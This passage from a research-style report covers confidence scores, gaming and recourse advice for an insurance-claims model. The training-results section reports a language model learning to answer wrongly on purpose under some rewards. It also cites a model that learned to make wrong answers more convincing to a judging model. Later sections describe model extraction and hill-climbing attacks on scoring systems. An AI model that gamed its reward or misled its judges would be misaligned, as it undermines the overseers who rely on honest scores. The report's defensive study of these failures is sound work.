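Tan and colleagues prove that a model can't gain by misstating its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose if, and only if, the reward meets three conditions (for smooth *f* and *g*):

1. At every confidence *c*, *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) equals *g*′(*c*)/*c*, where the prime marks the rate of change.
2. That common value is never positive.
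3. At zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition comes from requiring the expected reward to be highest at *c* = *p*. Its rate of change must be zero there, so *p* *f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*) = 0, which rearranges to the equation above. The second condition means that greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.

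The third condition prevents sabotage. When an honest model becomes slightly more likely to be right, its expected reward changes at the rate *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*). By the second condition, this gap never shrinks as confidence increases, so it is smallest at zero confidence. If the gap isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere, and being right more often never lowers an honest model's expected reward.

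This makes a reward easy to check. At zero confidence, the Brier score gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails. Adding 1 for a right answer makes both scores 0, which just passes. Keeping that added 1 but doubling the Brier penalty gives a right answer −1, which fails again. A flat reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also passes, but it doesn't reward the model for stating any particular confidence. In the experiments, models trained on this flat reward were the most overconfident.

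The safe rewards can also be understood through a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. The insurer's 90% threshold reflects the same 9-to-1 ratio of losses to savings, measured against sending every claim to review. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted mixture of such quizzes with different thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

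The weights determine which mistakes the reward penalizes most. Giving every threshold equal weight produces *f*(*c*) = *c* and *g*(*c*) = *c* + ln(1 − *c*). If a model has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 90% then lowers its expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. With the Brier penalty, either error lowers it by 0.04. An insurer that worries more about paying invalid claims than about unnecessary reviews might prefer the equal-weight reward because it penalizes overconfidence more.

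### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards mainly on Qwen2.5-3B, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of reading questions. For one reading set, they removed two source texts from each question. Easy questions lost two irrelevant texts, medium ones lost one relevant and one irrelevant text, and hard ones lost both texts needed for the answer. The table shows accuracy after training. DeepMath and BigMath are the maths sets, and the logarithmic penalty replaces the squares in the Brier score with logarithms.

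| Reward | Reading, easy | Reading, medium | Reading, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 plus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| 1 plus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| 1 plus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

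When trained on the Brier score alone, the model learned to get almost everything wrong. With the double penalty, accuracy on the reading questions fell by 16% on the easy ones, 45% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones, compared with training for right answers only. The theory predicts this pattern, because a wrong answer raises the expected reward only where the chance of success is low. With the logarithmic penalty, a wrong answer raises the expected reward on any question with less than about a 65% chance of success, and this penalty did more damage. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

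The theory predicts the mathematics results less well. With the double penalty, the model should have given up only on questions where its chance of being right was below 50%, but on DeepMath it gave up on every question. Perhaps its chances were lower early in training, and once it stopped attempting questions, it could no longer earn rewards for correct answers. On the hard BigMath questions, accuracy barely fell even though the average chance of being right was well below 50%. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will find and use such a loophole.

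Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good results either, even though it removes the incentive to answer wrongly. The reward that gives every threshold equal weight meets all three, but it led to only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53.1% when confidence didn't affect the reward.

Giving up can be useful. If answering "Unknown" sends a claim to an adjuster, an insurer may want its model to do so whenever its chance of being right is low. Tan and colleagues show how to shift a safe reward so that giving up scores higher on average than answering when that chance is below a threshold the developer chooses. The double penalty unintentionally sets this threshold at 50%.

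### Agents paid or selected by confidence

Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward equal to its stated confidence *c*, whether or not its answer is right. The agent does best by always stating 100%, and it gains nothing by being right. If the developer gives the reward only for right answers, the expected reward is *pc*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. The agent now has a reason to be right, but it still does best by stating 100%. Stating its true confidence can be the agent's best choice only if the developer penalizes confident mistakes.

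Selecting agents by confidence favours overconfident ones, as it does with prompts. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time but always states 95%. A developer who selects by confidence keeps the second, less accurate agent. Giving 1 point for each right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty from every answer gives the first agent an average of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The Brier score alone would also rank the first agent higher, but an agent that was always wrong and stated 0% confidence would beat them both.

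The driver's agent differs because the insurer's model, not the agent, states the confidence. If the agent's developer uses that confidence score as the agent's reward, the reward never depends on whether the claim is valid, whatever formula the developer chooses. The same problem arises when a model judges answers without an answer key. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which a model trained to satisfy such a judge learned to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. Its wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, so an insurer might gain little protection by having a second company's model check the first.

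An insurer could also train its model on the model's own confidence by accident. If it automatically pays claims at 90% confidence, records them all as valid and later retrains the model on those records, the model learns to treat any gamed claims among them as valid. In SPELL, a system Yang and colleagues also discuss, the model that checked answers learned only from its own majority votes. Its errors could build up until it marked every answer correct. The developers limited this by also testing it on questions whose answers a fixed rule could verify.

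These experiments are weak evidence of how users behave. Training adjusts a model over many rounds of scored answers. A driver rarely files a claim, already knows what happened in the car park, and may be honest or afraid of committing fraud. The deliberately wrong answers are especially poor evidence about her, because she doesn't state the confidence score and gains nothing from a claim that fails. Only experiments with people, such as the one in Kenya, can show how often users try to raise a score.

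## How should the feedback be designed?

An insurer can choose how much its app tells a driver about her claim. It could tell her only that an adjuster will look at it, or show her a score that changes with every word she types. More detail helps her send the right evidence, but it also helps someone with an invalid claim, or a firm that handles thousands of claims, learn what raises the model's confidence.

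### Six levels of feedback

The table compares six things the app could show a driver whose claim scores 70%.

| Feedback | Example | What an honest claimant gains | What a gamer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | "An adjuster will look at your claim" | Nothing she can act on | One yes-or-no answer per attempt |
| Broad band | "Medium confidence" | A rough idea of how strong the claim looks | A signal whenever a change crosses into another band |
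| Factors that mattered | "The photograph and the missing invoice" | A place to start, and grounds for complaint if a factor is unfair | A list of what to alter, but not how |
| Request for specific evidence | "Photograph the whole bumper from two metres away" | A clear task | A list of what to forge |
| Exact target value | "With two more repair items on the invoice, you would score 92%" | A way to judge whether the effort is worthwhile | The contents of the forgery |
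| Live score | 70%, 71%, 74% as she types | Quick confirmation that an upload helped | A guide to which changes to keep |

The honest claimant benefits mostly from the request for evidence. She knows what happened in the car park, so once she knows what to photograph, a forecast of the score helps her little. If her evidence falls short, an adjuster will look at the claim anyway. A gamer needs the forecast much more, because he can choose what his invoice contains and wants to know what will pass.

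The levels also differ in how much each answer can reveal. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, a choice of three bands 1.6 bits, and a whole-number percentage 6.7 bits. A live score gives an answer after every change, so the total grows quickly.

An app without a live score can still flag some problems immediately. For example, it could warn the driver that a photograph is too dark to read, as long as the program that checks brightness has no access to the claim's score.

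### What the advice reveals about the model

In model extraction, someone collects enough of a model's answers to train a copy that gives nearly the same answers. A claims intermediary with a copy could test a thousand versions of a claim in private and submit only the best one. The insurer's limit on attempts would then do little to prevent gaming.

Exact target values can make a model very easy to copy. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single counterfactual can reveal the whole decision rule of a linear model. The earlier example with checkable evidence *a* and a formatting cue *b* shows how. A claim with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 scored 50%, and the smallest straight-line change that brought it to 90% added 0.44 to *a* and 0.88 to *b*. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the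 changes are in the same proportion as the model's weights, 1 to 2. The new claim lies exactly on the boundary, where *a* + 2*b* = 1.44 + 2 × 0.88 = 3.2. The claimant has learned from one piece of advice that any claim passes if *a* + 2*b* is at least 3.2.

How much the advice reveals depends on how the program measures distance. If it minimises the sum of the changes, the advice is to add 1.10 to *b*, and many different pairs of weights would have produced the same advice. For measures like this, Otto and colleagues show that *p* + 1 counterfactuals are enough for a model with *p* features, or 31 for a model with 30. "Robust" counterfactuals, which stay valid if the person misses the target slightly, double the number of queries, because the attacker also needs *p* + 1 ordinary answers. These results are about decisions, but they also apply to a confidence threshold in logistic regression,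 where a fixed confidence corresponds to a straight boundary. They assume that the attacker can submit any input and that the advice is exactly optimal, but a real app's advice might not be.

Copies of more complicated models are less exact. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) gave their program 100 accepted cases, 100 rejected ones, and counterfactuals for the rejected ones, with no further queries to the hidden model. Across four data sets and three types of model, the copies agreed with the original on 70% to 91% of new cases. An older method treats each counterfactual as an ordinary accepted case, which misplaces the boundary because counterfactuals tend to lie close to it. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the older method's copy agreed with the original 42% of the time, compared with 86% for the new method's copy.

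Those averages probably overstate what a gamer would gain. Zhao and colleagues warn that high overall agreement can hide disagreement near the threshold, where the cases a gamer cares about fall. Their own purpose is benign, which is to let outsiders check a company's model for unfairness without the company's help.

Naming the factors that mattered appears to leak much less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts of a published attack that uses explanations to choose which inputs to try next. The explanations come from LIME, a popular program, which ranks the features and gives the range each value falls in, such as "income between $30,000 and $45,000". Across six data sets and five types of model, choosing features by rank worked no better overall than choosing them at random, but using the edges of the ranges made copies of the model up to 41 percentage points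 more faithful.

But LIME by default puts the edges at the quartiles of its background data, so an attacker with similar data can work them out. Using their own edges and a better search, Magara and colleagues beat the published attack by 7 points on models with continuous features, without requesting any explanations, so an insurer would gain little by withholding the edges. The researchers' attacker did receive the model's probabilities with every answer, so the result suggests that naming factors adds little risk, but not that showing scores is safe.

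*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. The most revealing type it describes is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature. In one study, copying a model that reads handwritten digits with 95% accuracy took ten gradients, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers. An app that told the driver how many points each feature would add would come close to giving her a gradient. Offering several varied counterfactuals, as ∇-CLUE does, also helps people copy models, because the suggestions fall on different parts of the boundary.

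An explanation can also reveal private details about the person who receives it. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM that report how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The attacker first submits invented customers to learn how features relate to reports, then uses a real customer's report to estimate that customer's private details. A driver who posts her explanation on a forum to ask for advice may therefore reveal private details without realising it.

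### Rebuilding faces from scores

Researchers in face recognition have studied the danger of detailed scores for over two decades. These systems store a template, a short numerical summary of a face, and give a match score to each new picture. Vendors used to claim that nobody could recover a face from its template. Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, did so using only the scores:

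1. Start with a picture of somebody else.
2. Make several versions by adding different amounts of a standard facial pattern.
3. Submit them all and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Repeat with another pattern until the score stops rising.

After about 2,500 rounds, the score had risen from 0.72 (two very different people) to 0.94 (a very probable match), and the picture had come to resemble the target. Encrypting the template would have made no difference. Adler points out that a match score, unlike a password check, shows how close a guess is, so an attacker can improve the guess gradually.

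The method is called hill climbing, and Soutar and colleagues described it in 1999. The BioAPI consortium, which wrote a standard for these systems, responded in 2001 by recommending that the systems round their scores, so that a small change to a picture would usually leave the score the same.

Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, found a way round this. His program adds noise to one quarter of the picture until the rounded score just drops by a step. A small improvement to the opposite quarter is then detectable, because it pushes the score back up. The program keeps the improvement, removes the noise and starts again. Adler tried it on five faces, with 135,000 comparisons per run. Even when one step could represent a difference of 10.6% in the system's confidence, every reconstruction matched its target with more than 95% confidence. Rounding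 slowed the attack and worsened the results, and with steps that large the reconstructions couldn't have fooled a system set to accept only 1% of impostors.

The same trick could work on broad confidence bands. A software agent could blur the driver's photograph until her claim just fell from "high" to "medium", then try phrases in the description one at a time and note which ones returned it to "high". Anyone who can make enough attempts can therefore detect small effects despite the bands.

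A system that answers only yes or no, as Adler advised in his 2003 talk *Regenerate Face Recognition Images*, can still reveal its templates. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered templates of 512 numbers almost perfectly from such answers. They treat the accepted inputs as a ball centred on the true template. Their program finds one input that the system accepts and moves away in a random direction until the system rejects it. It then halves the gap between the accepted and rejected inputs 20 times to locate the ball's surface. It does this in 513 directions and calculates the centre from the resulting points.

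The same reconstruction took 513 attempts with scores. With only yes-or-no answers, it took an average of 10,360 attempts on a system that wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, and 11,260 on one that wrongly accepts 0.1%. Withholding the score therefore made the attack take about 20 times as many attempts, which is useful only if something also limits the number of attempts.

### Reporting only clear gains

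Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem. Contestants submit predictions for a set of test cases, see their scores on a public leaderboard, and try again. After enough attempts, some fit the quirks of the test cases instead of getting better at the task. According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), the competition host Kaggle addressed this mainly by limiting how often people could submit and, to a lesser extent, by rounding the scores. It also calculated the final ranking on separate cases whose results contestants hadn't seen.

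Blum and Hardt propose a rule for the public scores called the Ladder. A contestant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and the score is rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise they see their previous best again. Suppose the app used a margin of 10 points. If the driver's claim rose from 70% to 78%, she would still see 70%, but if it rose to 83%, she would see 80%.

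The rule works for competitions because the display can change only a few times. With a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, there is room for about ten improvements, however many submissions a contestant makes. For *k* submissions and *n* test cases, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score grows no faster than

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

Under Kaggle's method, the error can grow with √*k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by 10, but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about a quarter. The basic version of the Ladder assumes each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed to keep the error small grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

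The Ladder's guarantee doesn't apply to insurance. The Ladder keeps a leaderboard score, which is an average over many cases with known answers, close to the contestant's true performance. The driver's score is a model's assessment of one claim, and changing how the score is displayed can't make that assessment correct.

The Ladder would hide small gains, which would stop an agent from testing one phrase at a time, but the agent could change many phrases at once. In the earlier example of an agent that rewords a claim, each change moved the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the effects simply add up, eleven changes have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so roughly one submission in six would exceed the margin. The displayed score also never goes down, so a driver whose invoice weakened her claim would still see 70% and have no reason to explain the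 invoice. For a single claim, an insurer would do better to show no score than to use the Ladder.

### The cost of secrecy

Even if every kind of feedback leaks something, secrecy can make the insurer's decisions less accurate, as Ghalme and colleagues argue in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They call the resulting increase in errors the price of opacity.

The school that wanted families with more than 100 books shows how this can happen. It asked for 150 because it expected families to buy up to 50, and a rule that depends on people responding to it works badly when they can't see it. Suppose the school keeps the number secret. A family with 120 books sees that a neighbour with 130 got in last year, buys ten more, and is turned down. The school has lost a child it wanted, and the family has wasted $100.

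In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, even the rule designed to withstand gaming made errors 11% larger when participants could see it. The rule didn't include a threshold that good candidates had to know about in order to meet, so hiding it did them no harm. Whether secrecy improves accuracy therefore depends a good deal on what the institution expects people to do.

In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) ask when a bank would choose to withhold recourse. In their model, the bank gains 1 for each loan repaid and loses 1 for each default. A rejected applicant can follow the bank's advice, which makes her more creditworthy, or copy the profile of someone the bank would accept. Applicants share their profiles with a fixed probability, set at 70% in the experiments, and the bank can't tell a copied profile from a true one.

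The researchers simulated this with data on law students, incomes and German borrowers. As the bank advised more people, the share who followed advice generally fell and the share who copied rose, because each piece of advice gave everyone else another profile to copy. A bank that cared only about its own returns would therefore often advise few people or none. Honest applicants would then need more effort to be accepted, and this tended to burden disadvantaged groups more.

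Chen and colleagues propose subsidising the honest option. When the subsidy covers the whole cost, everybody chooses that option. Small subsidies can widen the gap between groups, because only people who were already close to acceptance can use them. An insurer might do the equivalent by paying the garage for an itemised invoice or sending somebody to photograph the car. Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies to penalties, which require a way to verify what people report and will sometimes punish an honest person by mistake.

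Their bank has no such way to verify anything, so withholding feedback looks very attractive to it. But when an insurer gets the invoice directly from the garage, copying another driver's invoice no longer works. The insurer also has more to lose by withholding feedback, because asking for a sharper photograph can save it the cost of many reviews.

### Who is responsible for a low score?

The moral case for recourse is that people need to be able to plan. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who argue that someone with recourse can reverse a single decision and also knows how to get a better one as her circumstances change. This matters most to someone the model has wrongly turned down, since without advice she may never find out what it got wrong.

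Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that such advice can hide the real reason for a decision. In their example, a bank rejects a 65-year-old's loan application mainly because of his age. The bank could truthfully tell him, "If you were five to ten years younger, you would have received the loan." He can't act on that, but it gives him grounds to complain. The bank could also truthfully say that he would have received the loan if he had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more. He can act on this second explanation, but if the bank gives only that one, it leaves out the main reason and makes the rejection seem to be due to his finances rather than its own policy.

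They compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because he had used flammable materials. He could truthfully tell his tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and installed several fountains. In their chapter, subtitled "The perils of algorithmic recourse", they conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding.

This is a strong objection only to giving advice without an explanation. The app could tell the driver both what lowered her score and what evidence would help. If the model lowered scores for claims filed at night and the app requested only a sharper photograph, the app would be hiding the real reason, as the bank did. An insurer worried that people would game the filing time should probably remove it from the model rather than from the explanation.

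### Telling people part of the rule

An institution can disclose some of what it knows, choosing its recommendations so that people do what it wants. Harris and colleagues modelled this in 2022 as Bayesian persuasion, a game in which one side knows the facts and commits in advance to a policy for revealing them. The other side knows the policy and follows a recommendation only if doing so is worthwhile given what the recommendation implies about the facts. Harris and colleagues show that, on average, neither side does worse than if the institution revealed nothing, and that the institution can do much better.

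An example shows where the institution's gain comes from. The driver thinks the model is equally likely to reward an invoice or headings in the description. Passing is worth $100 to her, an invoice costs $30 of effort and headings cost $10, and she has time for only one. Without advice she adds headings, because she expects to gain $40 from them after effort and only $20 from an invoice. The insurer would prefer the invoice.

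Suppose the app recommends an invoice whenever the model rewards one, and also in two thirds of the cases where the model rewards headings. A recommendation to include an invoice is then right 60% of the time. When the driver sees it, an invoice is worth 0.6 × $100 − $30 = $30 to her, and headings are worth 0.4 × $100 − $10 = $30, so she has no reason to disobey.

| Policy | How often she gets an invoice | Her average gain |
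|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0% | $40 |
| Reveal the rule | 50% | $80 |
| Persuade | 83% | $40 |

The insurer gets many more invoices, but 40% of the people it sends for one gain nothing from getting it. The driver does no worse than with no feedback, as the theory guarantees, but only half as well as under full disclosure. An insurer that knows its model rewards headings should correct the model. Persuasion also requires claimants to know the feedback policy and believe the insurer will stick to it, which is a lot to expect of someone who files one claim in ten years.

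A less troubling kind of partial disclosure is to request true and useful evidence while keeping the weights and the current score private.

### Pairing advice with detection

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model how lenders and borrowers adapt to each other over time. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Borrowers who would repay can apply as they are or pay to look even better. Those who wouldn't repay can fake a good application at a cost of 1 or really improve at a cost of 5, and a loan is worth 50 to them. Choices with above-average payoffs become more common.

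Without advice or reliable detection, the outcome is usually bad for honest borrowers. All lenders become strict, all good borrowers pay to look better, and all the others fake improvement. If moderate lenders can detect every fake, 96% of starting points lead to an outcome where lenders are moderate, good borrowers bear no extra burden, and the rest really improve.

Perfect detection by every lender is unrealistic, so in a third version, strict lenders detect fakes and tell rejected applicants how to improve. From most starting points, all borrowers then end up improving, but good borrowers still have to go to some trouble to look better. From other starting points, the population cycles. When most lenders are moderate, faking spreads. Lenders respond by becoming strict, faking is no longer worthwhile, borrowers improve, and lenders relax again.

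Even limited detection works, given the payoffs. If a share *x* of lenders are moderate, faking has a payoff of 50*x* − 1 and improvement has a payoff of 45. Faking is better only when *x* is above 92%, so an 8% chance of meeting a strict lender is enough to deter it.

The argument is much weaker for insurance, because a driver whose collision never happened has no honest way to make her claim valid and gets nothing unless she fakes it. With the same numbers, faking is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 2%, so without a penalty, detection would have to catch 98% of fakes. Advice and detection support each other when the fact can still change, but when it can't, advice helps honest people supply evidence and detection has to deal with dishonest ones largely by itself.

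### What the law requires

Laws on explaining automated decisions mostly require reasons, not advice on how to get a better result. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Under the official commentary, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" can be enough. This corresponds to the third level in the table. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a further notice when a company uses a credit report against someone, but in insurance this covers decisions about offering and pricing a policy, not about paying a claim. Many states separately require insurers to explain why they denied a claim, but sending a claim to an adjuster isn't a denial.

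European law can require more detail. In case C-203/22, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complicated formula was not enough. The court suggested that a company might explain the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

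That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which for a linear model can reveal the whole rule. Where trade secrets are at stake, the court said, the company must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The right applies to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects, so it may not cover an insurer whose adjusters actually decide the doubtful claims.

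Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since worked on postponing the rules that define and govern these systems to December 2027, so the right may be of little use before then. In any case, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not claims for car damage.

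So an insurer can largely choose what its app tells the driver. Where a duty does apply, naming the factors that mattered will usually do much to meet it, and Magara and colleagues' results suggest that these factors are also among the safer things to disclose.

### Rules for resubmission

The app will ask some claimants for more evidence, so it has to let them submit again. They might then change something other than the evidence. The insurer can reduce this risk by rescoring a claim only when it contains something new that a third party can confirm, such as an invoice sent by the garage or footage from the car park's operator. The driver could still correct her description, but the correction would go to an adjuster and not produce a new score. The model should also keep everything she has already sent, so she can't swap an unflattering photograph for a better one.

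These rules will be awkward for some honest people, since small garages may not send invoices electronically and some car parks have no cameras. A claimant who can't get confirmation should go to an adjuster without penalty. Evidence that fails the check should also lead to a review, because the check will sometimes be wrong.

Attempts should be limited even when the evidence is verified. If attempts are independent, as assumed earlier, an invalid claim has a 37% chance of passing within twenty attempts, but only a 7% chance within three. The limit should apply to the collision, not the account, so that nobody gets three more attempts by opening another account. Uploads that fail only because they are too dark to read needn't count towards the limit.

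An intermediary can get around a limit on attempts per claim by combining what its clients learn. The face experiments give a rough idea of the scale, although a claims model has a different shape and no two claims are alike. At three attempts each, 171 clients could collect 513 scores, but it would take about 3,450 clients to collect 10,360 yes-or-no answers. If the app gave exact target values from a linear model, one client might be enough. An insurer that gives detailed feedback therefore can't rely on a limit on attempts.

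The last safeguard is a second check that claimants can't query, like the separate test cases Kaggle used for its final ranking. Suppose everyone makes twenty attempts at the first model, so that only 86% of the claims that pass are valid. If the second check then clears 95% of those valid claims and 30% of the invalid ones, 95% of the claims that pass both are valid, and the expected loss on each falls from $140 to about $50.

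This works only if claimants get one attempt at the second check and aren't told the result. With twenty independent attempts, nearly every invalid claim would get through. The app should therefore send any claim that fails this check to an adjuster and show the claimant the same message as for any other doubtful claim.

The second check should also use different evidence. The same phrases may mislead another language model that reads the same description. Rewording the claim is less likely to affect the result of a phone call to the garage.

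## How can the advice be audited?

An insurer that limits attempts and adds a second check still has to find out whether its advice helps. The central test is whether accuracy rises as much as confidence after people follow the advice. If the model's scores were initially calibrated and only confidence rises, people have learned from the advice how to game the model.

### A before-and-after audit

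Suppose a model's average confidence across 1,000 claims is 70%, and 70% of its answers are right. The app then asks half the claimants for a document and tells the other half to reword their descriptions. Afterwards, average confidence is 92% in both halves, and overall accuracy is 75%.

| Claims | Confidence | Accuracy | Mistakes the confidence implies | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, before advice | 70% | 70% | 300 | 300 |
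| All 1,000, after advice | 92% | 75% | 80 | 250 |
| 500 asked for a document | 92% | 90% | 40 | 50 |
| 500 told to reword | 92% | 60% | 40 | 200 |

An insurer that tracked only accuracy would see it rise from 70% to 75% and might keep both kinds of advice. Comparing accuracy with confidence reveals a 17-point gap, and splitting the claims by advice shows that the gap comes mostly from the reworded claims. Requesting a document worked. Those claims had 50 mistakes instead of the expected 40, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The reworded claims had 200 mistakes, too many to be explained by chance.

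The new wording didn't change what happened in the car park, but it lowered accuracy by switching some of the model's answers from "invalid", which was correct, to "valid".

Auditing the advice requires knowing which answers were right, but the insurer automatically pays any claim that scores above 90% and never learns whether it was valid. Auditors therefore have to send adjusters a random sample of claims, regardless of score, and the adjusters shouldn't know the score or which advice the claimant received. Reviewing 100 claims from each group would measure accuracy to within about 6 percentage points for the document group and 10 for the rewording group, and would cost $20,000 at $100 per review.

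### How overall calibration hides a failure

Now suppose the model had given every claim 75% confidence after the advice, with the same accuracy in each half as before. Its average confidence would equal its overall accuracy, but it would be 15 points underconfident about the claims with documents and 15 points overconfident about the reworded ones.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a larger example of this problem, with 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. The model's scores were correct in the first cluster, too high by 1 unit of log-odds in the second, and too low by the same amount in the third. For cases that the model scores at 70%, the true chances in the three clusters are therefore 70%, 46% and 86%. If each cluster has the same number of cases at that score, the average true chance is 68%, so an ordinary calibration plot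 shows almost nothing wrong.

Their program finds such clusters without having them specified in advance. It learns to place cases near one another when the model makes similar errors on them, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. On the artificial data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They also applied it to twelve language models on four sets of real questions and often found regions of overconfidence and underconfidence, though some models had much the same bias everywhere.

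An audit can also miss a failure when few people follow the bad advice. If 50 of 1,000 claims were reworded, with 92% confidence and 60% accuracy, and the model was calibrated on the rest, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would be 1.6 points.

An insurer can check whether a model is calibrated within many overlapping groups at once, a property called multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. Engineers list the features that matter, and the program finds groups with miscalibrated scores and corrects those scores. On more than 120 models, it reduced calibration error in 86% of cases. An insurer could include the type of advice among the features.

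Tax and colleagues also distinguish between the size of an error and the strength of the evidence for it. A 5-point gap might be 20 times as large as chance would typically produce in a big group, but only twice as large as chance would produce in a small one. An auditor who searches thousands of groups will find some that look bad by chance, and should test those again on new claims.

Calibration within groups still doesn't make each individual score right. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that cases with the same score can have different true probabilities, even when the model is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible. The document group in the example might still contain a few forged invoices that the honest ones outweigh in the average.

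### Why some claimants should get no advice

A before-and-after comparison can credit the advice with changes that it didn't cause. If a hailstorm brings in many obviously valid claims during the audit, both confidence and accuracy will rise. The insurer can allow for this by choosing some claimants at random to receive no advice. The auditor then calculates

(rise in confidence − rise in accuracy) with advice − the same difference without advice.

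If claims without advice stay at 70% on both measures, this comes to 2 points for the document request and 32 points for rewording.

The comparison must include everyone the app advised, whether or not they followed the advice. Suppose half the people asked for an invoice send one, and 90% of their claims are valid, compared with 50% for everyone else. An audit of the first group alone would show excellent results. But if the model keeps its confidence at 70%, the average across both groups, for people who didn't send an invoice, it is overconfident about them by 20 points, because not sending one was evidence against their claims.

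The case for withholding help at random comes mainly from medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. If researchers then refit the score to the new records, they will underestimate the risk for the women who needed the aspirin. A holdout set avoids this by leaving some randomly chosen patients without a score, under ordinary care, and fitting the new score to them. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, because doctors didn't choose them at random. For the same reason, claimants who ignored the advice can't serve as the insurer's comparison group.

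Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding patients out, though it seems unethical, is often better than the alternative, since an inaccurate score harms everyone who relies on it. They prove that a well-chosen holdout set can keep the total cost proportional to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the size of the population, so a population a thousand times larger would have only a hundred times the cost. The insurer's position is easier, because it can score every claim privately and withhold only the advice, and a claimant without advice still gets an adjuster.

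The records should also link the two versions of each claim. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) develops methods for learning the effects of recourse from such pairs. The methods allow for changes in a person's hidden circumstances between the two decisions, as when a loan applicant loses her job while paying off a debt. Such changes matter less for a claim about a collision, which has already happened.

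An auditor might add another group, whose members receive an empty request such as "Please confirm your description". The closest existing experiment is in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Language models tried to identify a city from a series of hints, and the researchers sometimes replaced a real hint with the useless question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." One of their confidence measures was P(True), which has the model judge its own answer. For one small model, P(True) rose by 11.75 points after the useless exchange and by 9.69 after a real hint. On average over four models, the rises were 5.64 and 14.07 points, so about two fifths of the rise after a real hint could have come from simply continuing the conversation.

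Zhang and colleagues propose instead asking the model whether the hints are enough to establish its answer. In one larger model, this measure fell from 14% to 3% after the useless exchange and rose to 28% after a real hint. In another, it fell by 12 or 13 points after either the useless exchange or a real hint. An insurer would therefore have to test any measure of confidence on its own model and also compare confidence with accuracy.

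### CLUE's test against a known truth

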